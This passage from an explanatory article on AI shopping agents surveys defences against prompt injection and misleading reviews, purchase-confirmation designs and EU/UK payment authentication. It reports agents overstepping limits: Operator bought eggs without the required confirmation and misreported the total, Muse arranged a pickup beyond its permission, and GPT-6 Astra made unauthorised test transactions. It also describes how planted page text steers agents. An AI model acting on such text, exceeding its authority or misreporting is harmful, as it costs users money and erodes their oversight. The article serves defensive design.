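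Shoppers can't easily use these figures to choose an agent. Around the end of May 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one and Google for none. OpenAI's later Gray Swan result has narrowed that gap.

### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on large numbers of planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI does this by having GPT-Red search for attacks that work, then training the model to resist them. In OpenAI's own tests, the model went from resisting 96.23% of indirect attacks to resisting 99.79%, cutting the failure rate to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

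Training adds little or no delay when Ruth places an order, because it happens before the model is released. But it may also make the model start to ignore legitimate instructions, such as the roaster's request to choose a grind. OpenAI says its method preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences against newly written attacks. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against an agent with no added defence, and just as often against SecAlign 70B, an open model trained to ignore planted instructions. The two used different underlying models, so SecAlign's training may still have helped compared with the model it started from.

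### Filtering what the agent reads and does

A filter can inspect a page before the model acts on it, or inspect an action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic uses both in Claude Code, its programming agent. An attack has to get past a check for planted instructions in the incoming text and then a separate check for dangerous actions.

The clearest measurements of the first check come from programming tasks rather than shopping. In a test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, the check reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. Against a stronger attacker, it reduced the share from 56.87% to 12.80%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Such a filter makes attacks much less likely to succeed, but an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed eventually.

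The quality of the filter also matters. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an older model, Opus 4.5, allowing 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no filter, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

Filters can also stop the agent from doing its job. *The Devil is in the Context* compared a small detection model called DeBERTa with PromptArmor, which uses a general language model to find planted instructions and remove them. Attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time with either one, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with DeBERTa.

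A third filter, MELON, runs the agent again with the user's request hidden. If the agent still tries to take the same action, the instruction probably came from the page. The second run roughly doubles the computation, and MELON didn't help in this test, since 20% of attacks succeeded. Debi and colleagues had suggested MELON and PromptArmor as protection for shopping agents but had not tested them.

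The percentages suggest that *The Devil is in the Context* used about 40 new attacks. If so, only one more attack succeeded with MELON (20%) than without a defence (17.5%), which is too small a difference to mean anything. The gap between completing 90% and 40% of tasks is too large to dismiss in the same way.

A second OpenAI model, called Auto-review, also checks certain actions before a Dot takes them. OpenAI tested it on 30 made-up cases in each of several categories, including spending money without sufficient approval. Auto-review generally did well, but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action. Ruth's request for "something similar" could easily create that kind of uncertainty.

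### Letting web pages supply facts but not decisions

Training and filters both rely on a model to recognise a bad instruction. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead limits what an instruction on a page can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how it divides the work. For Ruth's order, it might go like this:

1. A planning model sees Ruth's request but no web pages. It writes a short program that searches for one-kilogram bags, reads the price and weight of each, selects the cheapest one under $30 and buys it.
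2. A second model reads the pages. It has no tools and can't place orders. It can only fill in the values that the program needs, such as a price.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before every action, the software checks those labels against fixed rules. One rule could be that the account receiving the money must come from Ruth's saved sellers and never from a web page.

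If a page contains an instruction to buy a grinder, the agent doesn't buy one, because the program has no step for that and the model reading the page can't add steps. That model can at most return a false value. The labels are there for that case, since a program with the right steps could still send money to the wrong account if a page supplied the account number.

In *The Devil is in the Context*, only 2.5% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, the lowest rate in the comparison, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. If there were 40 cases, CaMeL let through one attack and finished 11 tasks, while PromptArmor let through three and finished 36. CaMeL probably finished so few partly because it has to plan before it sees any pages. A person buying a kilogram of coffee who finds that a roaster sells only 250-gram bags will put four in the basket, but a program that didn't allow for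 this may stop. Reading each page with a separate model also takes extra time.

Later designs try to make CaMeL more useful. The original checks its rules only just before each action, so an order could fail halfway through. CaMeLoT can also check the plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the protection to several agents working together, such as a shopping agent that passes an order to a payment agent. It keeps web page text out of the instructions that one agent's planner receives from another.

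Outside text can still influence which of the planned steps the agents take. Suppose Ruth's program buys her usual coffee if it is in stock and otherwise orders from a second roaster. A page that falsely lists the usual coffee as sold out would make the program buy from the second roaster. The program would have worked as designed, because Ruth had allowed both purchases.

### Catching a steered choice

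CaMeL is therefore better at preventing purchases that nobody requested than at preventing someone from steering a requested purchase. If Ruth asks for the best-reviewed beans, the reviews are supposed to determine what she gets, so a dishonest review that the agent accepts as true can change the purchase without containing any instructions.

Filters that look for instructions have the same weakness, because misleading text doesn't have to contain one. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) tested four commercial browser agents on a page with a misleading review. The share of trials in which they chose the attacker's listing ranged from 20% for OpenAI's Codex browser to 100% for Microsoft Edge and Brave. The study also found that a more selective search engine reduced the danger, mainly because the misleading page reached the model less often.

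A steered choice is easier to catch when Ruth's request includes something that software can check. If she asks for "the cheapest one-kilogram bag with delivery included" instead of "the best beans", ordinary code can compare the totals at the checkout, and praise for the beans wouldn't change the ranking. A dishonest seller could still lie about the quality.

Ruth could also limit the agent to sellers she has used before. That would block a purchase from a stranger even if the listing's text fooled the model. But it would exclude honest roasters she has never tried, so she would have to choose a new seller herself when none of her usual ones has a suitable bag.

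## Asking the buyer to confirm

In January 2017 CW6 News, a television station in San Diego, ran a story about a six-year-old in Texas who had ordered a dollhouse through her family's Amazon Echo. The presenter, Jim Patton, said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Viewers then told the station that their Echos had tried to order dollhouses. Later retellings turned these attempted orders into a wave of unwanted deliveries.

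There is evidence that devices tried to order dollhouses, but not that any were delivered. Patton told The Verge that the station had received a handful of reports and that he didn't think any device had completed a purchase (*Amazon's Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV*, 2017). Amazon told GeekWire that a customer must ask Alexa to order a product and then answer "yes" when Alexa asks for confirmation. Snopes, a fact-checking site, tried versions of the girl's request on two devices a month later, and Alexa never got as far as asking for confirmation. Only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and Alexa then showed the item and price and waited for a yes. Snopes also couldn't find any viewer who had received an unwanted dollhouse.

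Patton's remark contained the word "ordered", so some smart speakers may well have asked the buyer to approve a purchase before it went through. If so, this confirmation step probably stopped the orders after the wake-word check had failed.

The confirmation step didn't protect the family in Texas, who received a $170 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies. It's unclear how the order went through, because in the log that the girl's mother showed reporters, Alexa seemed to reply that it couldn't find an answer. If Amazon's description is right, somebody must have said yes, and a six-year-old can easily do that.

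### What each kind of confirmation proves

Confirmation can take several forms. The table compares five, counting a ban on voice purchases as the strictest.

| Design | What it shows | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken "yes" | The microphone picked up something that sounded like agreement | Children, guests, television and mishearing |
| Four-digit spoken code | The speaker knew the code | Anyone who has overheard it |
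| Tap on a screen | Somebody touched the button | A child at the screen, or an agent that can press the button itself |
| Approval on the owner's phone, with a face or fingerprint check | The owner, or someone able to pass the check, approved what the screen showed | Approving without reading, or a screen that shows the wrong order |
| Voice purchasing switched off | Nobody can complete an order through the speaker | It refuses every genuine order too |

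A spoken yes is convenient because Ruth can give it with flour on her hands. But people say "yes" all day in a kitchen, so the agent could mistake an unrelated yes for confirmation. A spoken yes also relies on the same microphone as the original order, which the agent may have misheard.

The four-digit code is much harder to produce by accident, since a random guess is right once in 10,000 tries. But the buyer has to say it aloud for every order, as Technipages points out. Ida would probably learn it by overhearing two orders.

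Confirming by tap requires a screen, which can also show the buyer what the agent is about to buy. If the screen is a kitchen display, only somebody in the kitchen can tap it. But on a shop's web page, a browsing agent can press "Place order" as easily as the buyer can. That click used to be good evidence that a shopper intended to buy, but it no longer proves that a person was involved.

Approval on a phone can be a separate channel, meaning that the confirmation does not pass through the microphone, web page or agent that received the original request. A voice on television can't approve a purchase on Ruth's phone. The face or fingerprint check also usually stops other people from approving one, but Gizmodo's *TV Report on Accidental Amazon Orders Triggers Attempted Amazon Orders* mentions another six-year-old, who used her sleeping mother's thumb to approve $250 of Pokémon toys.

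Some messages to Ruth don't reach her through a separate channel. Her agent reads her email, so a confirmation link sent there would pass through the agent that made the mistake. So would an approval request, even one from her bank, if the speaker read it aloud and Ruth answered aloud.

### What Alexa requires

In 2017, Echo speakers accepted voice orders by default, and Alexa couldn't yet recognise who was speaking. Android Central's later guide, *How to stop Alexa from buying things*, says that voice ordering is on when the owner sets up the speaker, and a later Android Police guide says that anyone can order on the account by default. Neither guide is dated, and Amazon's instructions don't state the default, so a new Echo may start with different settings.

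The stricter options are clearer. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* shows that the customer has to turn on the four-digit code. In Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*, the setting that disables voice purchasing is called "No one". With that setting, Ruth could still buy coffee in Amazon's app or on its website.

Some of Amazon's newer features change when the customer approves a purchase. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes Auto-Buy, which purchases a product automatically once it reaches a target price. The customer approves the purchase when setting the target, which could be weeks before the charge. Another feature, Scheduled Actions, can add items to the cart for the customer to review before checkout.

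Amazon's Buy for Me feature buys products from other companies' websites. Amazon says the customer first confirms the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon checkout page. This page is a stronger check than a spoken yes because it can show costs that weren't in the original request, such as the $15 delivery charge on Ruth's coffee.

### When other shopping agents have to ask

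OpenAI and Meta currently use the simplest rule: ChatGPT Wallet and Muse ask before every purchase. When Google announced an automatic checkout for tracked prices in November 2025, it said the shopper would have to confirm the purchase and delivery details before Google paid. Its browsing agent in Chrome, announced in January 2026, was also designed to stop for confirmation before buying anything. In November 2026, GeekRadar reported that Google Search could now read a user's Wallet but that paying still took a separate step.

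A rule that the agent must ask the buyer to confirm is useful only if something enforces it. Either the model can decide when to ask, or the payment system can block payment until the buyer approves.

ChatGPT Wallet puts a check in the payment system. There is no payment token without the user's approval, so an agent that forgets to ask cannot pay. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an intermediate layer, a second agent called the Sentinel that runs separately on the same machine. The Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user for permission when needed. This should catch some of Muse's mistakes, but the Sentinel still has to recognise which actions need permission.

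### The $31 eggs

In February 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent that could use a web browser, by asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He wrote in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) that he had logged in to grocery delivery services so that Operator could search them, and hadn't thought about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

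Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order. Operator then moved to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Without asking for permission, Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and spent $31.43 in total, including delivery, service and bag fees, a tip and a priority charge.

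OpenAI's rules required Operator to get confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. Fowler's instruction was real and no attacker was involved, but the agent went beyond the instruction, and the only safeguard against that relied on the agent itself to stop and ask.

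Operator also reported the wrong total afterwards, $19.68 instead of $31.43. Fowler thought Instacart's checkout screen had probably hidden some of the fees from Operator. If Operator had asked for approval and written the request itself, it might well have asked him to approve $19.68. A reliable confirmation needs the actual total from the shop or payment company, not the agent's summary of it.

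AARP reported that ChatGPT agent, the successor to OpenAI's Operator, also asked for permission before making purchases, and that OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI has since withdrawn it. Models have improved, but GPT-6 Astra still made some unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's tests, so it is risky to let the model alone decide whether to ask the buyer.

A wallet that pays only after approval might not have stopped Operator's purchase for Fowler either. Operator used a card that Instacart already had on file, so the request would never have reached the wallet. If Ruth connects a shop that has her card saved, she needs to know whether the agent's approval rule covers that card too. As written, Meta's rule does cover saved cards.

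Standing permissions can cause a similar misunderstanding. Matt Robb had allowed his agent, Muse, to reply to messages on Facebook Marketplace, and it treated making an appointment with a buyer as a reply. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb expected Muse to ask again before arranging a visit. Instead, it arranged the sale of a keyboard without his realising that anyone was coming, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes before leaving without it.

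### How much difference a separate channel could make

No company has published enough figures to calculate how many accidental purchases confirmation prevents. The rough estimate below shows how the steps combine. It starts with 0.4 false activations an hour, the highest average rate in the 2020 tests with television dialogue, and all its other inputs are assumptions.

| Step | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
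| False activations per hour of television | Measured in a laboratory | 0.4 |
| Four hours of television a day, all year | Assumption | 584 false activations a year |
| One in 500 sounds like an order | Assumption | 1.17 apparent orders a year |
| Alexa wrongly hears a "yes" after 5% of those | Assumption | 0.058 purchases a year |
| Ten million such households | Assumption | 584,000 purchases a year |

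For one household, 0.058 purchases a year is about one every 17 years. For the company, it is 1,600 a day.

If approval on a phone replaced the spoken yes, and people wrongly approved 0.1% of these accidental orders, the total for ten million households would fall to about 11,700 a year. With a spoken four-digit code that a stray sound matched once in 10,000 times, it would fall to about 1,170. But this calculation covers only accidents, and someone who has heard the code could use it to place an order deliberately.

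If Ruth orders coffee every week, the phone check requires her to approve 52 genuine orders a year. Compared with the spoken yes, it prevents about one accidental purchase every 17 years, or one for roughly every 900 approvals. That isn't worth the effort for a $24 bag of coffee that she can drink anyway. The check is easier to justify if the agent can also buy a $900 espresso machine, or if Ida regularly says yes.

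### When one source supplies both the order and the yes

Multiplying the rates this way works only if the chance of hearing a yes after that particular order is 5%. That might be roughly true when the smart speaker mishears a conversation, asks whether to buy coffee, and someone happens to say "yes" to something else. It is wrong if both the order and the "yes" come from the television.

Suppose a character in a drama orders coffee from a voice assistant and says "yes" when it asks for confirmation. If a real smart speaker nearby accepts the order, it may be very likely to pick up the "yes" too, with a chance closer to 100% than to 5%, because both sounds come from the same scene.

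Even a small share of such cases matters. If one in ten of the apparent orders came with its own yes, and the speaker always accepted it, the overall chance of a yes would be:

(0.1 × 100%) + (0.9 × 5%) = 14.5%

The annual total would rise from 584,000 purchases to about 1.7 million. The estimate for phone approval would stay at 11,700, because approval requires Ruth's fingerprint and the drama can supply only a voice.

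A broadcast also reaches many homes at once. Even with Amazon's check for unexpected broadcasts, 100,000 out of a million speakers might still respond. If all 100,000 treated a line from the programme as an order and 5% then picked up an unrelated "yes", they would make 5,000 purchases. If the programme itself included a "yes" and half of the speakers accepted it, they would make 50,000, probably within a minute or so.

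An attacker who can send sound to the microphone can supply a second spoken answer as well as the first, so asking for another one doesn't add an independent check. A spoken code helps only as long as the attacker doesn't know it.

Text can also defeat two checks at once. If a misleading page leads the agent to treat a case of twelve bags as "the usual", the approval request it writes for Ruth may describe the case that way too. Her phone is physically separate from the kitchen speaker, but the description she reads on it still comes through the agent.

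### Approving without reading

The estimate of 11,700 depends heavily on the assumption that people approve only one accidental order in a thousand. If they approve more than 5%, the phone does worse than the spoken yes did in the original calculation.

| Accidental orders approved on the phone | Purchases a year across ten million households |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,700 |
| 1% | 117,000 |
| 5% | 584,000 |
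| 20% | 2.3 million |

Research on computer warnings suggests the low figure is optimistic once approval becomes routine. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning and fell further with more repeats, which means people were processing less of what was in front of them.

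In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues asked people to respond repeatedly to the same pop-up box, then changed some of its text. After many repeats, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third of what it was after few. An approval screen creates much the same situation. Ruth may see 50 requests for the right coffee, then a 51st for a case of twelve.

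People do heed some warnings, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and phishing sites and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, they continued past 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. The large differences between browsers suggest that design matters. Repetition may matter too, since Firefox could remember an exception and not show the user the same warning again.

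The requests many companies send to an employee's phone to approve each login are closer to phone approval for purchases. In 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Uber said the contractor didn't approve the requests at first but eventually accepted one. In guidance on such attacks the same year, Microsoft reported that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. That is ten times the rate in the estimate above, though logging in is different from buying, and a purchase request at least shows a price.

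Figures for AI agents come mainly from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. Those users may still be reading the requests, since a careful user would approve 93% if that share were sensible. To measure carelessness, Anthropic would need to know how often people approve bad requests.

Experience also changes how people supervise an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This can work for a program, which the user can correct, but it is less useful for a purchase, because the agent may already have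 paid by the time the buyer notices a mistake.

Shopping should be easier in one respect, since Ruth usually knows what she asked for and a price gives her a reason to look. But GeekRadar notes that a Muse shopping task can stay open for days. If the approval request arrives on Thursday while she is at work, she may not remember whether she asked for one bag or two on Monday.

### Asking only about unusual purchases

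An agent can reduce fatigue by asking less often. Ruth's agent could order without asking if the coffee and roaster are the usual ones, the price is no more than $24 plus the normal delivery charge, and at least five days have passed since the last order. Any other purchase would need her approval. If she makes 52 usual orders and six others in a year, she would see six requests instead of 58, so she might read each one.

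The rule would stop the case of twelve, the espresso machine and the $19 bag from an unknown roaster. It would let through an accidental order for the usual coffee, which may be the most likely accident in a household that often orders it. But the family would end up with only one extra bag of coffee that it drinks anyway, and the five-day gap would stop repeats.

Ordinary software can apply all of those conditions. If a language model has to judge what is unusual, the agent is again deciding when to ask, which Operator got wrong. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests that this judgement is hard. Claude Code's automatic check for risky actions wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of those in a small collection of real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions. A shopping check might do better, because buying coffee involves far fewer kinds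 of action than programming, but there seems to be no similar public test of one.

Alexa has offered a simpler version, an older setting that required a code only from speakers it didn't recognise. When voice recognition worked, this stopped Ida while letting Ruth and Sam order without a code. But the setting checked only whether the speaker was familiar, so it would have let Ruth's misheard order through.

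### Showing the item, price and seller

An approval screen should show every detail that could be wrong with the purchase. For coffee, that means the product, the number and size of the bags, the seller, the delivery date and the total including delivery. The total alone is weak evidence that the purchase is right. GeekRadar's shoes were the wrong size even though the price was correct, and a steered purchase from an unfamiliar seller might even be cheaper than usual.

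The items and total that ChatGPT Wallet shows cover most of this list. The seller's name should be just as prominent, because planted text may change only which shop gets the order. The details should come from the basket the shop will charge for, because a screen based on the agent's summary may repeat an error like Operator's $19.68.

Showing buyers more information doesn't guarantee that they will read it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' pop-up box also displayed the changed text, and many people who had repeatedly seen the box missed the change. A screen could instead emphasise what differs from Ruth's last order, such as "12 bags, last time 1" or "new seller". That would make a mistake easier to spot, though nobody seems to have published a test of it with shopping agents.

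### Requiring an active choice

The most encouraging designs in the pop-up experiment made people interact with the text that might have changed, instead of just pressing a button. With those designs, more repetition did not reduce the share of people who responded to the change. Designs that only delayed the button also helped, but they did not hold up as well against habit.

Companies have adopted a similar idea, called number matching, for logins. The login page shows a number that the user has to type into the phone app. A person who gets an unexpected request can't approve it by reflex, because they don't have the number. For a purchase, Ruth could choose the quantity from a short list or type the total. If she typed 24 and the basket came to $264, the payment would stop.

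Requiring confirmation for every small order would annoy people. Ruth would soon switch it off, or buy her coffee on the roaster's website instead. It makes more sense to ask her about the few purchases that are unusual for her or expensive, where an extra five seconds matters little.

An active choice also does little to stop a steered purchase. If a fake review had led the agent to a dishonest seller, Ruth could read the seller's name, pick one bag, type the correct total and still approve the order.

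## What bank and card payments already require

If Ruth lived in Dublin and her usual bag of coffee cost €18, her bank might have to check the order regardless of what her agent did. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a 2015 law, requires banks to authenticate many electronic payments. Britain kept the requirement after leaving the EU. The United States has no equivalent. In *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, the consultancy Reply expects regulation to shape agent shopping in Europe and technology to drive it in America.

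### Two independent proofs

Strong customer authentication is the European rule that many electronic payments need two independent proofs that the payer is the account holder. PSD2 recognises three kinds of proof:

- Knowledge: something only the user knows, such as a password or PIN.
- Possession: something only the user has, such as a phone or a card.
- Inherence: something the user is, such as a fingerprint or a face.

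The two proofs must come from different categories, so a password plus a PIN isn't enough. They must also be independent, so that a thief who gets one doesn't automatically get the other. A single phone can supply both, for example when a fingerprint unlocks a secret key stored on it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets the detailed standards, allows this if the bank keeps its software separate from the rest of the phone and can detect tampering.

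An agent can weaken this independence even without an attack. If Ruth gives the agent her banking password and lets it read the text messages in which her bank sends one-time codes, the agent can supply both proofs, and the bank can't tell that Ruth took no part. A fingerprint check on her own phone doesn't have this weakness.

### An approval for €18 is void at €180

For payments made over the internet, the bank must also use dynamic linking, which ties an approval to one amount and one payee. Ruth's order would go like this:

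1. The bank shows Ruth the amount, €18, and the roaster's name.
2. Ruth approves with her two proofs, which produces an authentication code for that amount and that roaster.
3. When the payment arrives, the bank checks that the amount and payee still match the code.

If the amount changes to €180, or the money would go to somebody else, the code is void and Ruth has to approve the payment again. The bank can accept each code only once, so the same approval can't be used to buy a second bag.

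The law doesn't prescribe a formula. A common method calculates the code from the payment details and a secret key:

Code = F(secret key, €18.00, roaster's account, one-off number)

F is a cryptographic function whose output changes unpredictably if any input changes. Without the key, neither the agent nor a dishonest shop can work out the code for €180 from the code for €18.

Dynamic linking would catch a delivery charge that the roaster added after Ruth's approval. It works less well with a standing permission. Someone apparently seeking guidance argues on the European Banking Authority's question-and-answer pages that long-lived access tokens may undermine the rule. A company holding such a token can start new payments without the user authenticating again. An agent with lasting access to Ruth's bank account could raise the same problem.

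### What happens in a 3-D Secure payment

3-D Secure is the usual way to carry out these checks for online card payments. It lets the bank that issued the card question the buyer during checkout on a shop's website. EMVCo, a standards body owned by the major card networks, maintains the specification.

The shop's payment software first sends a message through the card network to Ruth's bank. The message contains the card number, the amount, the currency and the shop's name, and usually includes the delivery address and details of the device and internet connection. The shop can add more, such as how long Ruth has had an account there.

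The bank, or a company working for it, then estimates the risk of fraud. Each bank has its own scoring method. An €18 order from Ruth's usual phone to her home address would normally score as low risk, while a €900 order from an unfamiliar computer to a new address would score much higher. If the risk is low and the law allows an exemption, the bank can confirm the payment without showing Ruth anything.

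Otherwise it issues a challenge. Ruth sees a window from her bank that shows the shop's name and the amount and asks her to enter a code or approve the payment in her banking app. If she passes, the shop receives a cryptographic proof and attaches it to its payment request. The bank can still refuse, for instance because she has reached her credit limit.

Agents make the risk score harder to interpret. An agent that browses from a data centre may look like a thief on an unfamiliar computer, which would lead the bank to reject genuine orders. But once the bank has seen the agent's computer many times, an order for the wrong coffee from that computer may look normal. A challenge also needs a person to answer it, so an order challenged while Ruth is asleep would probably fail.

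The message includes little about what Ruth asked the agent to do. EMVCo is developing a way for shops, banks and card networks to share that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### Passkeys and the screen that shows the payment

Anyone who sees a one-time code can type it in. Passkeys avoid this weakness. When Ruth creates a passkey, her phone generates two linked keys. The bank gets the public key, and the private key stays on the phone or in an encrypted store shared by her devices.

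To authenticate Ruth, the bank sends the phone a random number. The phone asks for her fingerprint, face or PIN, then signs the number with the private key. The bank verifies the signature with the public key. Ruth never sees a code she could read out or forward. The phone uses each passkey only with the website or app it belongs to, so a fake bank site can't get a signature that works at the real one.

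An ordinary passkey login doesn't show that a customer approved a payment, because the customer's phone signs only a random number. The signature also has to cover the amount and the payee. Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard, has the browser display these details and include them in what the passkey signs.

Even a valid signature shows what Ruth intended only if her screen displayed the payment correctly. If her agent could change that screen, it could show €18 while her phone signed for €180. Approval should therefore take place on a trusted surface, which is a screen or app that is not run by a language model, shows the user what is about to be signed, and records the approval. The Commission's standards already require banks to protect the payment details shown to the payer against alteration.

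A bank's own app meets this need fairly well, because its figures come from the shop through the card network and not from the agent. A challenge from the bank would have shown the true total for the eggs Operator bought. But if the agent can operate the whole phone, including the banking app, the approval is separate from the agent only if it requires a fingerprint or face check that the agent can't complete.

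### How an agent could buy without a fresh check

Banks don't have to authenticate every payment. The table shows the main cases in which an online purchase doesn't need a fresh check, with thresholds from the European Commission's current standards. The authentication rule applies only when the payer starts the payment, so the last case is not technically an exemption.

| Route | Conditions | What it could mean for the coffee |
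|---|---|---|
| Low value | Up to €30 each, and either no more than €100 in total or no more than five payments since the last check | The agent buys several €18 bags in a row |
| Trusted payee | Ruth has put the roaster on a list kept by her bank, and passed a check when she did so | Any order from that roaster, with no set maximum |
| Recurring payment | Same amount and same payee, with a check when the series begins | A fixed €18 subscription |
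| Low risk | Up to €500, depending on the bank's or payment company's fraud rate | An order that looks normal for Ruth |
| Merchant-initiated payment | Ruth has given the roaster permission to charge her later | The roaster charges her card when it sends more coffee |

The low-value exemption applies whoever the seller is, so it could let through a payment for an €18 bag from a dishonest roaster that had steered the agent. If the agent ordered twelve bags from the usual roaster, Ruth's bank could let the €216 payment through without asking her, because the trusted-payee exemption doesn't limit the amount.

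The low-risk exemption depends on how much fraud the bank or payment company has had on similar payments:

Fraud rate = value of fraudulent payments ÷ value of all payments of that type

For online card payments, the rate can be at most 0.13% for exemptions up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. A company with a rate of 0.05% could therefore exempt the €216 order if it found nothing suspicious about the payment, such as abnormal spending, signs of malware or an unusual location. Twelve bags might count as abnormal spending for Ruth, depending on the bank's software.

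These exemptions are optional, and Ruth's bank can insist on a check whenever it likes. If it used the low-value exemption for weekly €18 orders, and she bought nothing else with the card, she would get about nine checks a year instead of 52, which would reduce approval fatigue.

### May an agent authenticate for its user?

Under current rules, using an agent doesn't by itself remove the need to authenticate the payer. The law firm Ashurst reads the EU and UK rules as requiring strong customer authentication whenever an agent starts a payment for someone, or sets up permission for a merchant to charge them later, unless an exemption or exclusion applies. The bank must then authenticate the payer with two of the three kinds of proof. On that reading, a credential that identifies only the agent wouldn't be enough. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, also finds that agent payments in the EU fall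 under PSD2 and its technical standards, and that there are no separate rules for them.

The main disagreement is whether an agent's purchase can count as merchant-initiated. Reply suggests using merchant-initiated card payments with explicit consent limited to the agent. Ruth would pass a check once, when she set up the agent, and the agent could then buy coffee while she was away.

Matt Berryman, who writes about payment authentication from inside the industry, rejects this in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026), based on the text of the EU's planned replacement for PSD2. He makes two main objections. First, a customer who tells an agent to buy something triggers the payment, not the merchant. Second, the permission has to go to the merchant under an agreement with the payer, but a shopper's permission usually goes to the agent. He adds that a shop can label a 3-D Secure request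 as an agent's purchase, but the label only records the shop's description of the payment and doesn't settle its legal status.

The second objection matters most for human-not-present purchases. If Ruth tells her agent to reorder whenever the coffee runs low, she may be asleep when it pays, and Reply could argue that she wasn't involved. But she gave her permission to the agent, not to the roaster. Berryman's reading fits the new text better, though that text isn't law yet. PSD2 doesn't define merchant-initiated payments, which leaves more room for argument today. Ruth could avoid the dispute by setting up a subscription with the roaster herself, but then her agent couldn't choose between shops.

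Wallets also raise the question of who carries out the check. Under the planned EU rules, the payer's bank could rely on ChatGPT Wallet's face or fingerprint check only if it had an outsourcing agreement with the technology company that provides and verifies those proofs. A successful face check inside an AI company's app therefore wouldn't automatically satisfy the bank's legal duty.

Freshfields (2026) advises that banks must decide whether to accept payments from agents at all, how to verify that an agent is legitimate, and whether they can make sure a payment matches the payer's instructions. *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* (Liang, 2026) reports that UK Finance, the banks' trade body, has asked for clearer rules on digital verification. According to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust, not automation*, UK Finance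 has also told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that combining agents, payments and bank data could create intermediaries able to buy things for consumers.

### New rules in the EU and Britain

The EU plans to replace most of PSD2's rules for payments with a Payment Services Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The member states' governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, adopted their position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) explains that the European Parliament still has to vote on the text, and that the chair of its economic committee said in May she would recommend accepting it without changes.

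The agreed text from April, in the Council of the EU's *Confirmation of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2026), keeps strong customer authentication and dynamic linking largely as they are. Several details matter for agents:

- Banks would have to authenticate customers who remotely order a new payment token or raise their spending limit. An agent could not quietly give itself a bigger budget.
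- Merchant-initiated payments would escape the check only if they happened without any interaction or involvement of the payer. Giving the merchant permission remotely, with the bank or payment company involved, would require a check.
- Banks could use two inherence proofs, such as a face and a fingerprint, if they showed that the two were independent.
- A customer could authorise recurring bank transfers of varying amounts with one check at the start, under an agreement with the payee on how often and how much it may ask for.

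The regulation leaves new thresholds to the European Banking Authority (EBA), which would have a year after the law enters into force to submit draft standards. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after entry into force, so if it entered into force in January 2027, most of it would apply from October 2028. The provision on varying bank transfers would apply immediately.

Britain is addressing agents more directly. In October 2026 the FCA said it planned a framework covering an agent's identity, the authority its user has delegated, accountability and how transactions are executed, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it published guidance for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the guidance mainly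 concerns agents that move money, borrow or invest as well as give information. Firms must work out which of these activities need the regulator's authorisation. This authorisation covers running the business and is separate from Ruth's permission for a particular purchase.

### What the fraud figures show

Strong customer authentication seems to have reduced the kinds of fraud it was designed for, especially with cards. The EBA and the European Central Bank jointly reported that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments that year (EBA, 2025). They found that the authentication rule still works against the older types of fraud, but warned that criminals increasingly manipulate people into making payments themselves.

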